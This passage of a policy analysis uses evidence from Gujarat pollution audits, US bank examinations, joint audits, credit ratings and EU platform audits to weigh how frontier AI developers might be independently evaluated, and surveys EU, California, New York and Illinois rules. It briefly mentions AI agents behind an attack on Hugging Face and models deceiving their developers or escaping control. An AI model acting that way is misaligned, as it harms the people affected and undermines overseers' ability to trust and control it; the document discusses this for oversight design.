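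The parts probably depend on one another. If auditors get higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money without doing better audits. If there are back-checks but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business. If someone else assigns the auditors but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring pollution, the auditors will probably keep inventing numbers.

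Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, which provides some evidence on the effect of that change. Reported pollution at the plants on new terms had been declining, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

The evidence on back-checks alone is weaker. After the colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been through a check there reported more accurately at other plants under that system. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a second reviewer alone, and Duflo and colleagues describe the result as tentative. They also cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, which found that higher wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely. These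 findings give little reason to expect the full effect from copying only the easiest part of the Gujarat reform.

### Twice as many inspections

At the same time, the researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on inspections by the regulator's own staff (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

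The suggested reason is poor targeting. The regulator normally inspects half of the plants less than once a year, but may inspect those it expects to be the dirtiest ten times a year. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random inspections would often have gone to plants with mild violations, which the regulator seldom punishes severely.

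But the regulator's targeting was far from perfect. The same model suggests that the regulator had poor information about which plants were polluting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Honest audits can provide that information, so the audit reform could make the regulator's existing inspections more useful.

The two experiments suggest that the terms of review matter more than the number of reviews, but neither compared them directly. One changed private audits while the other changed government inspections, and the audit reform also added visits in the form of back-checks. A regulator with twice as many inspections and the freedom to choose where to send them would probably have achieved more. The safer conclusion is that extra reviews can do little if they go to the wrong places.

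The closest AI equivalent of a random inspection is probably another evaluator running standard tests on whatever model is due for release. A targeted inspection would follow up on a specific concern, such as an unexplained incident or a safeguard that no outsider has tested. Developers know best where to look, which is a good reason to give reviewers access to incident reports, but not to let developers decide what gets reviewed.

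### Who pays AI evaluators

According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropists and the AI companies themselves provide most of the money for outside assessment. Letting the companies pay has advantages. They have plenty of money, funding grows with the demand for reviews, and nobody needs to pass a law. It is also how auditing normally works. The Gujarat researchers said in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

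The objection is that Gujarat's old system also worked this way. Paying evaluators the same fee whatever they find helps, but they may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. Other industries often limit how much of an auditor's income can come from a single client, typically to 10% or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would work for frontier AI, because there are so few clients. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI would get 20% from each. Auditors could get below the limit by also working for smaller AI companies or selling other services, though selling consulting to the companies they audit would create a new conflict of interest.

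METR, which takes no money from AI companies, avoids this problem but still needs their permission to examine unreleased models. The equivalent in Gujarat would be changing who pays the auditor but letting the plant decide whether to admit them. Refusing company money also leaves the evaluator dependent on donors, whose support Koivula and Tlaie call unpredictable and insufficient for a larger field.

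Government funding is steadier, though it can change with each budget. The UK AI Security Institute has about £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues, which makes it much larger than most nonprofit evaluators. It does not need developers' fees, and it can draw on national security expertise that nonprofits lack. But government institutes tend to specialise in the risks that matter most to their own governments, and ministers may have reasons to want a national AI company to pass. An institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement also has the same problem with access as METR.

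Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. They suggest each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million for a top company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, partly to address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

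This proposal is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, because it combines central payment with assignment by someone other than the company. The main difference is that the Gujarat regulator could order plants to take part. Even so, about 30% of plants in the sample submitted no audit in a given year, and there were signs that under the old system the dirtiest plants were especially likely to submit none. A voluntary fund would probably attract the developers that least need watching. Another worry is that Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to get the fund started. Because all the contributors could leave, the people running the fund may be almost as reluctant to upset them as an auditor is to upset its one big client.

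Brundage and colleagues list several variations, including an industry-wide levy, a pool run by a regulator, and payments from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They don't yet recommend any of them because there is so little evidence about which works, but in January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year.

### Who chooses them

Paying reviewers centrally does not stop a company from shopping for a friendly reviewer if the company still chooses. OpenAI and Anthropic picked the outsiders who now work inside them. Some proposed laws would also leave the choice to the developer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes developers would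 typically select and pay the organizations that certify them.

Supporters of licensed verifiers think licensing would solve much of this problem. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers retain their own auditor rather than use government-licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. The evidence from Gujarat gives some reason for scepticism, because auditors under the old system there were also certified by the government, could serve one client only for a limited time, and could lose their certification. These safeguards failed because the regulator rarely checked whether the reports were true. A licence would be more effective if the issuing authority also did back-checks.

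Under full assignment, a regulator or independent fund would choose the reviewer, and the developer would have to accept that choice. This would remove reviewers' incentive to be known as lenient and make it harder for a developer to drop a reviewer after a bad report.

Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators because they are much less interchangeable than pollution auditors. Any certified firm can take a standard sample of waste water, but a lottery might send a biology specialist to assess a developer's network security. The authority would have to match specialists to questions, and with only a few dozen organisations in the field, it might have only one or two candidates for some questions. Developers would also object to opening their source code to people they didn't choose, which is reasonable given the damage a leak could do. It would help to check assessors' security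 before they join the pool, and to let developers object to an assessor for stated reasons, as long as being too critical doesn't count as a reason.

Frequent reassignment gives auditors less time to learn a client's affairs. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last more than a year where this learning takes a long time. This seems to apply to AI developers, since an outsider has to learn the company's models, monitoring tools and internal procedures before finding subtle problems.

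### Insurance in place of a chosen auditor

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers lose their own money if they underestimate the risk. Koivula and Tlaie describe a precedent in Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection.

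Insurers should want accurate reviews because mistakes cost them money. Suppose an insurer covers up to $10 billion of damage. A careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss that large, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Ignoring overheads, the fair premiums are $100 million and $300 million. An insurer that mistakes the careless developer for the careful one loses $200 million a year on average, so it has reason to hire a demanding auditor. The developer also has a reason to improve, because that would lower its premium. Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals" for auditing services, though two of their many contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company.

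But the insurer only has a financial reason to prevent losses it would have to pay. If an accident could do $1 trillion of damage, an insurer with a $10 billion limit would bear 1% of it. Because disasters are rare, an insurer's bad judgement can also go unnoticed for a long time. The insurer that charged the careless developer too little would have a 74% chance of going ten years without a claim, and would probably look well run until then. A developer could shop around for an insurer that underestimates its risk.

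Some proposals therefore bring in other sources of capital. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory, government-run AI disaster insurance programme, in which developers pay a risk-priced fee for each training run above a certain size. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing power used. Such a fee is hard to dodge, but computing power is only a rough guide to danger. If the fee depended on nothing else, careful and careless developers would pay the same for runs that used the same amount.

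Another option is a catastrophe bond, described in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors put up collateral, and the developer pays them something like an insurance premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of the collateral. Regulators could require a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of a licence. This would bring in investors willing to bear extreme risks, but someone would have to define the catastrophe in advance and later decide whether it had happened, quite possibly during litigation between the developer and the investors.

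A more basic objection is that insurers need the auditors they are supposed to replace. According to an article in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER Act, insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risks, and independent verification would make an insurance market possible. Compulsory insurance would therefore mainly change who hires the auditor, though that could still be a big improvement.

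Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* compares insurance to a shipping choke point. In 2012, the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude oil by cutting off the insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. If AI developers need insurance to operate and no insurer will provide it, the requirement amounts to a ban. That might be the right outcome for a model too dangerous to insure, but insurers could just as easily withdraw because they don't understand the technology, which would shut down careful developers along with careless ones.

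### Pollution has units

In Gujarat, everyone agreed on what the auditors were supposed to measure. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and the colleges used the same equipment and procedures. If an auditor's readings were repeatedly much lower than the colleges' readings, the most likely explanation was that the auditor had cheated.

There is no unit for measuring the risk that an AI model will deceive its developer. Two honest evaluators can disagree because they used different prompts, gave the model different tools or had different ideas about what counts as deception. Brundage and colleagues say that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague for anyone to verify. A back-check is therefore easiest when the claim is narrow, such as the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a particular version of a model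 refuses. The version matters because a developer may update the model between the first measurement and the back-check, and there is no consensus on how large a change makes an earlier review out of date.

Paying auditors for accuracy is even harder to copy. The Gujarat bonus rewarded auditors for matching the back-check, which was sensible because the back-check was close to the truth. An AI evaluator paid to match a second evaluator might leave out an unusual finding that the second was likely to miss, and those are the findings that justify having more than one evaluator. It would be better to test evaluators on faults that are known to exist. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract by Rahman in which the employer randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. A developer could plant a flaw in a test version of a model and pay evaluators a bonus for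 finding it, as long as someone other than the developer chose the flaw.

The reform may also have less false reporting to correct in AI. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making up their numbers. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators, whose more obvious problems are too little time and access. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a polluting plant's electricity, and no regulator yet routinely imposes a penalty that severe on AI developers. Without one, more truthful reports might change developers' behaviour less than they changed that of Gujarat's worst polluters.

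Assigning auditors and paying them centrally are easier to transfer to AI audits than back-checks or pay for accuracy, because assignment and central payment don't require anyone to know how dangerous a model is. But if nobody checked the results, these two measures would also constrain a dishonest auditor the least.

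## Evidence from banks, company accounts, credit ratings and online platforms

The Gujarat experiments mostly changed the terms on which a single auditor worked. In several older industries, more than one reviewer judges the same company. American banking offers the best evidence, because two government agencies take turns examining the same banks on a fixed schedule.

### Two examiners at one bank

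A US bank can get its charter from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank belongs to the Federal Reserve System, and otherwise the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. Under the Riegle Act of 1994, the two supervisors can take turns conducting the examinations, which occur every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. Congress intended to reduce red tape, but the change also created a natural experiment for economists.

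Every full bank examination ends in a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Bankers call it CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks care about the rating because a worse one can raise their deposit insurance premiums and make it harder to open branches or merge.

Banks can choose their regulator by changing their charter. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a new federal supervisor after its previous ones had increased their scrutiny of its property appraisals and criticised one of its riskier kinds of mortgage. Because banks can switch, it is usually hard to tell whether a regulator is lenient. If its banks get better ratings, the regulator may be lenient or the banks may be sounder.

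Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by comparing each bank with itself. Because examiners alternate on a schedule, there is no reason for a bank to be in worse shape in the years when federal examiners visit. If its ratings are consistently worse in those years, the examiners must differ. The sample covers 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010, all rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination because weaker banks do not qualify for alternation.

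Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners. Their ratings were 0.095 points worse on average, equivalent to marking about one bank in ten a full grade lower. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. Agarwal and colleagues write that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. The ratio in the pooled counts is about 1.6, but it was 2.7 for the Federal Reserve and 1.5 for the FDIC, each compared with the state examiners it alternated with.

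The gap was widest for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement, and narrowest for liquidity. This is a concern for anyone comparing reviews of AI developers, because judging whether a company manages its risks well is most like rating the management component.

CSBS (2012), which represents state regulators, objected to an early draft of the study. It pointed out that the two agencies share their conclusions and often attend each other's examinations, especially when a downgrade is likely. It also said that regulators often changed ratings between examinations during the financial crisis, which the draft had denied. CSBS was defending its members' reputation, but it knows how examinations work.

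Coordination alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the agencies talk to each other, their ratings should be closer together than fully independent ratings would be, so the true gap could be larger. Coordination would be more of a problem if federal staff tended to take the lead at banks already in trouble, but the results did not change when Agarwal and colleagues left out the larger banks that state and FDIC examiners visit jointly.

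Another possibility is that a federal examiner marks a bank down early because a more lenient examiner is due next. CSBS says this has no basis in practice, but the data cannot show whether it happens, because the study measures how differently the two agencies rate banks when they know about each other. Either might rate banks differently alone.

### How banks responded

Under federal examiners, banks reported slightly more capital, lower profits and more bad loans. The share of non-performing loans rose by 0.04 percentage points from an average of 1.16%. A change of examiner would not itself make loans go bad, so the rise probably reflects more honest bookkeeping. New lending did not noticeably change. The effects were all small, which is unsurprising because the next examiner arrives in a year or so.

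Banks also prepared for federal examiners, and their reported expenses, profits and bad loans began to change in the two quarters before the examiners were due. Agarwal and colleagues call this window-dressing and think it makes the measured gap between examiners smaller than the real one.

More recent work shows how much an examination can change what a company reports about itself. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) examined how often banks revised financial statements they had already submitted. Among banks within a year of failure, 30% revised their equity downwards in the quarter after an examination, and 2% revised it upwards. In the five years before failure, the typical bank's ratio of equity to assets fell by about 9 percentage points, and about 4 of those points appeared only after revisions. The revisions followed examinations closely, and the link was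 stronger when federal examiners led the examination, but some of the losses would presumably have come out later anyway.

### Whether the stricter examiner was right

CSBS also objected that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate, and this applies well beyond banking. If Apollo Research finds a problem where METR finds none, Apollo may have looked harder or raised a false alarm.

Agarwal and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the federal examiners were often right. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed. A bank whose past gap was one standard deviation larger was also about 40% more likely to end up in severe distress, after controlling for how bad its ratings had been and how much the examiners had disagreed in either direction. But leniency was not randomly assigned to states, and some bank failures are probably desirable, because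 there may be too little risk-taking in an economy where no bank ever fails.

Correia and colleagues came closer to a real test by using the same rotation during the 2008 crisis. Banks last examined by a state regulator were due for a federal exam early in the crisis, for reasons unrelated to their finances. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing during the crisis by 3.2 percentage points, a large effect given that the average chance was 3.4%.

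Supervisors usually decide when a failing bank closes, so this result is not necessarily an argument against strict examiners. The strictly supervised banks recognised more of their losses, paid out less in dividends and, if they failed, closed about a year sooner. Their failures also cost the FDIC less relative to their assets. In effect, lenient examiners left open some banks that stricter ones would have closed.

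The strictly supervised banks also lent less across all types of loans, including business loans, which had lower default rates in the crisis. Correia and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off, and think some temporary leniency can be sensible in a crisis. Banks that were examined strictly early in the crisis tended to receive further scrutiny, because overstretched supervisors concentrated on banks they had already identified as troubled. The findings, which the researchers call preliminary, therefore reflect more than a single examination, and one strict review of an AI developer with no follow-up might achieve much less.

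### Why examiners differ

State regulators seem to have been lenient mainly out of concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was around 50% wider. State regulators were therefore most lenient when banks were most likely to need attention. Government institutes that test their own country's AI companies could face similar pressure.

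Examiners also seem to have been more lenient when they knew less. States that spent more on training or had more experienced examiners tended to be closer to the federal standard, though the link with training was weak. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, which suggests that hiring more evaluators may not be enough to fix weak evaluations.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient with banks in the hope of being hired by them. States whose examiners more often left for jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because banks wanted to hire competent examiners. The data come from online CVs, and state averages can hide favours by individual examiners. Still, the finding is some evidence against assuming that an evaluator who might later work at OpenAI will be lenient with it.

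*Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) studied individual bank examiners, whom agencies assign almost at random, and found that even colleagues differed over how serious each issue was and how much weight it deserved. Management alone accounted for almost half of the total weight. Banks that drew a tougher examiner raised capital and cut lending for years. Banks also cut some lending in advance because they didn't know how tough their next examiner would be.

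Ratings that included examiners' discretion predicted a bank's future troubles better than a simple formula based on hard data, so removing that discretion would not be an improvement. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues found that moderate limits on the weight given to subjective components improved accuracy and reduced disagreement. For AI audits, this suggests agreeing on how much each part of a review should count, while leaving assessors some discretion to report that something seems wrong.

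### Both at once or in turns

Before the rotation began, both agencies examined the banks in every cycle. That period is a closer comparison than the rotation for OpenAI, where several reviewers work at the same time. *Inconsistent Regulators* also uses the switch to rotation, comparing state-chartered banks with similar national banks over the two years before and after it.

After the switch, the state-chartered banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the comparison banks, and the share of loans they reported as non-performing fell by 0.15 percentage points. Both changes would be expected if supervision had become more lenient, which is how Agarwal and colleagues interpret them.

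The switch also halved the number of federal examinations, which weakens this as evidence for overlap. A strict federal examination every year, with no state examiner, might have worked just as well as the old system. The analysis also assumes that the stricter agency dominated when both were present. It supports having a strict reviewer at every review, but provides little evidence on whether a lenient second reviewer adds anything.

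### Two signatures on company accounts

Joint audits of company accounts, in which two firms sign one report, are a more direct test of duplication. According to IFAC's *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, Denmark required them for all listed companies from 1930 to 2005, and France is the largest economy that still requires them for listed companies with consolidated accounts. In the model of Deng and colleagues, the second firm at best added nothing.

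Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied the effects of Denmark's decision to drop its joint audit requirement, using data on listed non-financial companies from 2002 to 2010. They found that joint audits cost more than single audits, with no significant difference in audit quality.

Audit quality is hard to observe, so Lesage and colleagues used "abnormal accruals" as a proxy. Accruals are the difference between the profit a company books and the cash it takes in. Some of this difference is normal, for example when customers haven't paid yet. The part that a statistical model cannot explain is called "abnormal". Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers are manipulating profits, or that the model doesn't fit the company well.

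The Danish result therefore does not show that the second auditor was useless. The Danish stock market is small, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. Two auditors might also catch a rare fraud without changing the average level of accruals. After 2005, companies could choose whether to keep both auditors, so those that did may have differed in other ways from those that didn't.

The extra cost is easier to establish, though its size is uncertain. Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA’s Call for a Joint Audit* cites a 2012 estimate by the consultancy London Economics that fees rise by 25% to 32%. In Denmark, some companies that switched to a single auditor got a discount at first, but this seems to have been due more to auditors competing for the work than to any lasting gain in efficiency. If so, a comparison made soon after the switch would exaggerate the long-run cost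 of the second auditor.

Studies in other countries found more evidence that a second auditor helps. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found that French companies audited by two of the Big Four firms had fewer signs of inflated profits than companies with one Big Four auditor or none. In Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary for most companies, *Do Joint Audits Improve Audit Quality?* (Zerni, Haapamäki and colleagues, 2012) found that companies with two auditors had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings.

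These results do not necessarily contradict the Danish ones. The Swedish study compares companies that chose to pay for a second auditor with companies that didn't, and a company that volunteers for extra scrutiny is probably more careful already. Statistical controls can only partly correct for this. Nearly every company in the French study had two auditors, so the study compares different pairs, and its results reflect the quality of the auditors more than the value of having a second one.

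Which firms are paired also matters in Denmark. *From joint to single audits* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2018) compares audits by a single big firm with joint audits by two big firms and, separately, with joint audits by one big firm and one smaller firm. A study that pools all joint audits could understate the benefit of a useful pairing by averaging it with a useless one.

The division of work may matter even more. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* notes that Danish law had no specific rule on how the two auditors should share the work, so one firm could presumably do nearly everything while the other did little more than sign. French standards require a balanced division, and each auditor must review the other's work. "Joint audit" therefore refers to quite different amounts of overlap in the two countries.

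Accruals had little to do with whether France and Denmark kept mandatory joint audits. Both countries introduced joint audits in the 1930s to make auditors more competent and independent, according to *Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits*. In the 1980s, growing audit networks tried to get around the requirement, which brought them into conflict with local auditors. The requirement survived this conflict in France but not in Denmark, so a rule's survival is poor evidence that it works.

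If two AI evaluators share a review, they should at least publish who did what, and each should repeat some of the other's work. Otherwise a developer may pay about 30% more and gain only a second evaluator's name on the report.

### Rating agencies that compete for the client

Credit rating agencies assess how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The big agencies earn most of their money from the borrowers they rate. A large company usually has ratings from at least two agencies. Unlike joint auditors, the agencies publish separate opinions, so anyone can see when they disagree.

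Standard & Poor's and Moody's dominated the credit rating business for decades, and critics often called for more competition. Fitch then grew into a serious third agency, with its market share rising at different rates in different industries. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies' ratings changed where Fitch became a bigger rival.

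The ratings got worse in three ways: they rose, they became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they became worse at predicting default. Safer borrowers could explain the higher ratings, but not why the ratings became less informative to investors.

There are two plausible explanations. A borrower with a third agency to turn to can more credibly threaten to leave a strict one. Competition also lowers an agency's expected future profits, so it has less to lose by damaging its reputation today. Both explanations would apply to AI auditors who depend on developers' fees, so adding more auditors could make the existing ones more lenient, even without any shirking.

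However, Fitch did not enter industries at random. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the corporate bond data in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings once they accounted for unobserved differences between industries. If Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising for other reasons, its growth would correlate with higher ratings without causing them. The finding about Fitch is much less secure than the one about bank examiners, whose rotation did not depend on the state of the bank.

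The entry of Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, had the opposite effect. *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared Standard & Poor's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began covering it. Afterwards, Standard & Poor's responded more to changes in credit risk, and its rating changes contained more information. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so this isn't a clean experiment either. But it fits the idea that a reviewer's work improves when a rival can embarrass the reviewer, and may get worse when the rival can only take clients.

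METR's funding makes it more like Egan-Jones than like Fitch, but Egan-Jones could rate a company from public information without asking permission.

The way regulators combine ratings also gives companies an incentive to shop for an extra one. Under a common rule for classifying bonds, the lower of two ratings counts, but if there are three, the middle one counts. Suppose one agency rates a bond just above the line between "investment grade" and "junk", and another rates it just below. With two ratings, the bond is junk. If the company buys a third, the bond becomes investment grade if that rating is above the line and stays junk otherwise.

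*Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2012) found that Fitch's ratings mattered mainly in this situation. It found little evidence that the third rating gave investors much extra information about credit risk. An AI law that used the stricter of two reviews but the middle one of three would likewise encourage developers to commission a third review when the first two disagreed. Regulators could easily mistake this for enthusiasm about oversight.

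### Yearly audits of online platforms

The audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act are probably the closest existing legal parallel to compulsory audits of AI developers. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether companies meet duties that are much vaguer than a legal limit on airborne particles, such as handling reports of illegal content, assessing risks to society and giving researchers access to data.

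Each company chooses its own auditor, but the auditor cannot accept fees that depend on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous year. Platforms first published audit reports under the Act in late 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, although it was already the financial auditor of both parent companies. TikTok chose KPMG, X chose FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator chose Holistic AI, a much smaller specialist.

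For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. Auditors therefore share a scale, as bank examiners do, but they have no common benchmark for applying it. For example, the Act requires platforms to decide on reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner but doesn't set a deadline in hours. The platform tells the auditor what benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor has to decide whether they are good enough.

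Suppose a platform deals with 90% of reports within 48 hours. An auditor who requires 80% within three days would give it a positive conclusion, and one who requires 95% within a day would give it a negative one, even if both measured its performance perfectly. If the platform set the benchmark, a positive conclusion may show only that it met its own target.

The overall opinion is even harder to compare, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 40 duties, and a fairly lenient auditor has a 2% chance of giving a negative conclusion on each one, independently. The overall opinion would be negative 55% of the time. With a slightly stricter auditor, who has a 5% chance on each duty, it would be negative 87% of the time. Two auditors who agree about almost everything could therefore give very different overall opinions. A comparison of platforms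 has to compare the conclusions on each duty, as well as the benchmarks.

Even that would not show which audit firm is stricter. Each platform has one auditor at a time, so if KPMG is harder on TikTok than EY is on Google, the reason could be the auditor or the platform. The bank study avoided this problem by comparing two examiners who took turns at the same bank. Platforms that change auditors allow a similar but weaker comparison, since a company may switch because it disliked the last report. The EU could get much better evidence by assigning a second auditor to a random sample of duties at each platform.

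The European Commission already duplicates some of the auditors' work, because it enforces the same duties that they check. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly over X's public archive of advertisements and its treatment of researchers who wanted data. Such decisions can provide a rough check on the auditors' findings. However, they are not a random sample, since the Commission investigates where it already suspects a problem. It may also examine a different period from the auditor.

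A platform that gets anything short of a positive opinion must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month. If it declines to follow one, it must explain why and say what it will do instead. This produces a public record of promised changes, which is missing from most reviews of AI developers. The record doesn't show whether users are safer, or whether the platform would have made the changes without an auditor.

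The table puts the four industries side by side, with credit ratings divided according to who pays.

| Industry | Kind of overlap | Who chooses the reviewer | Effect on findings | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Duplicate, with examiners taking turns | A fixed schedule, after the bank chooses its charter | Federal ratings are about 0.1 points worse on a five-point scale | Banks report slightly more capital and bad loans; in the 2008 crisis, weak banks closed sooner and lending fell |
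| Company accounts | Partly duplicate, with one shared report | The company | No significant difference in Denmark; some French and Swedish results favour two auditors | Unclear, because the accounts are the measure of both audit quality and company behaviour |
| Credit ratings paid for by borrowers | Duplicate, with separate opinions | The borrower | Older agencies' ratings became higher and less informative as Fitch grew, but the cause is disputed | Not measured in these studies |
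| Credit ratings paid for by investors | Duplicate, with separate opinions | The agency decides whom to cover | Standard & Poor's ratings became more informative | Not measured in these studies |
| Online platforms | Duplicate between auditor and regulator, usually with one auditor per platform | The platform chooses its auditor; the law gives the Commission its role | Differences between auditors are hard to separate from differences between platforms | Platforms must answer recommendations publicly; the effect on users is unknown |

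## What laws and public authorities require, and where their reviews overlap

The laws written specifically for frontier AI developers are even newer than the Digital Services Act, and they mostly require disclosure. Developers must publish their safety frameworks, report on their models and notify a government office of serious incidents. Few of these laws require an outsider to check whether the documents are true. The only American statute that does is in Illinois, and its audits start in 2028.

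### The European Union

The EU AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

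The Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but those that sign its voluntary Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each model with systemic risk. Most of the large developers signed in 2025, while Meta declined and has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process, or if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

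The exception for failed searches could become important because evaluators are scarce. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A developer that offers a week of access to a model may well find no qualified evaluator willing to do the work.

The AI Office can also test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't contain the information it needs or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can ultimately restrict a model or take it off the European market. The developer, an outside evaluator and the AI Office could therefore each test the same model for the same risk, but only the developer's test is certain to happen.

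### Three states with one template

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires these developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2025).

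The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks, but a developer that hardly uses them could presumably comply by saying so.

New York's RAISE Act was originally quite different from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that when Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed changes with the legislature to bring it into line with California's law. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also copies the statement of purpose in Emerging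 Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), but changes "but" to "and" in the phrase "more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care.

Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three statutes as using the same core template. The main addition in Illinois is a requirement that large developers retain an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, except for the audits, which start a year later.

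When one state copies another's law, compliance is easier for developers, but any mistakes in the law are copied too. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* gives New York's definition of a critical safety incident, under which losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. California's definition has the same limit. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so developers might not have to report a repeat of it as a loss of control in either state. They might have to report it on another ground, for example if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe. The EU's Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which would probably cover the attack and so add coverage that a second state with the same definition does not.

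### Verifiers without compulsory verification

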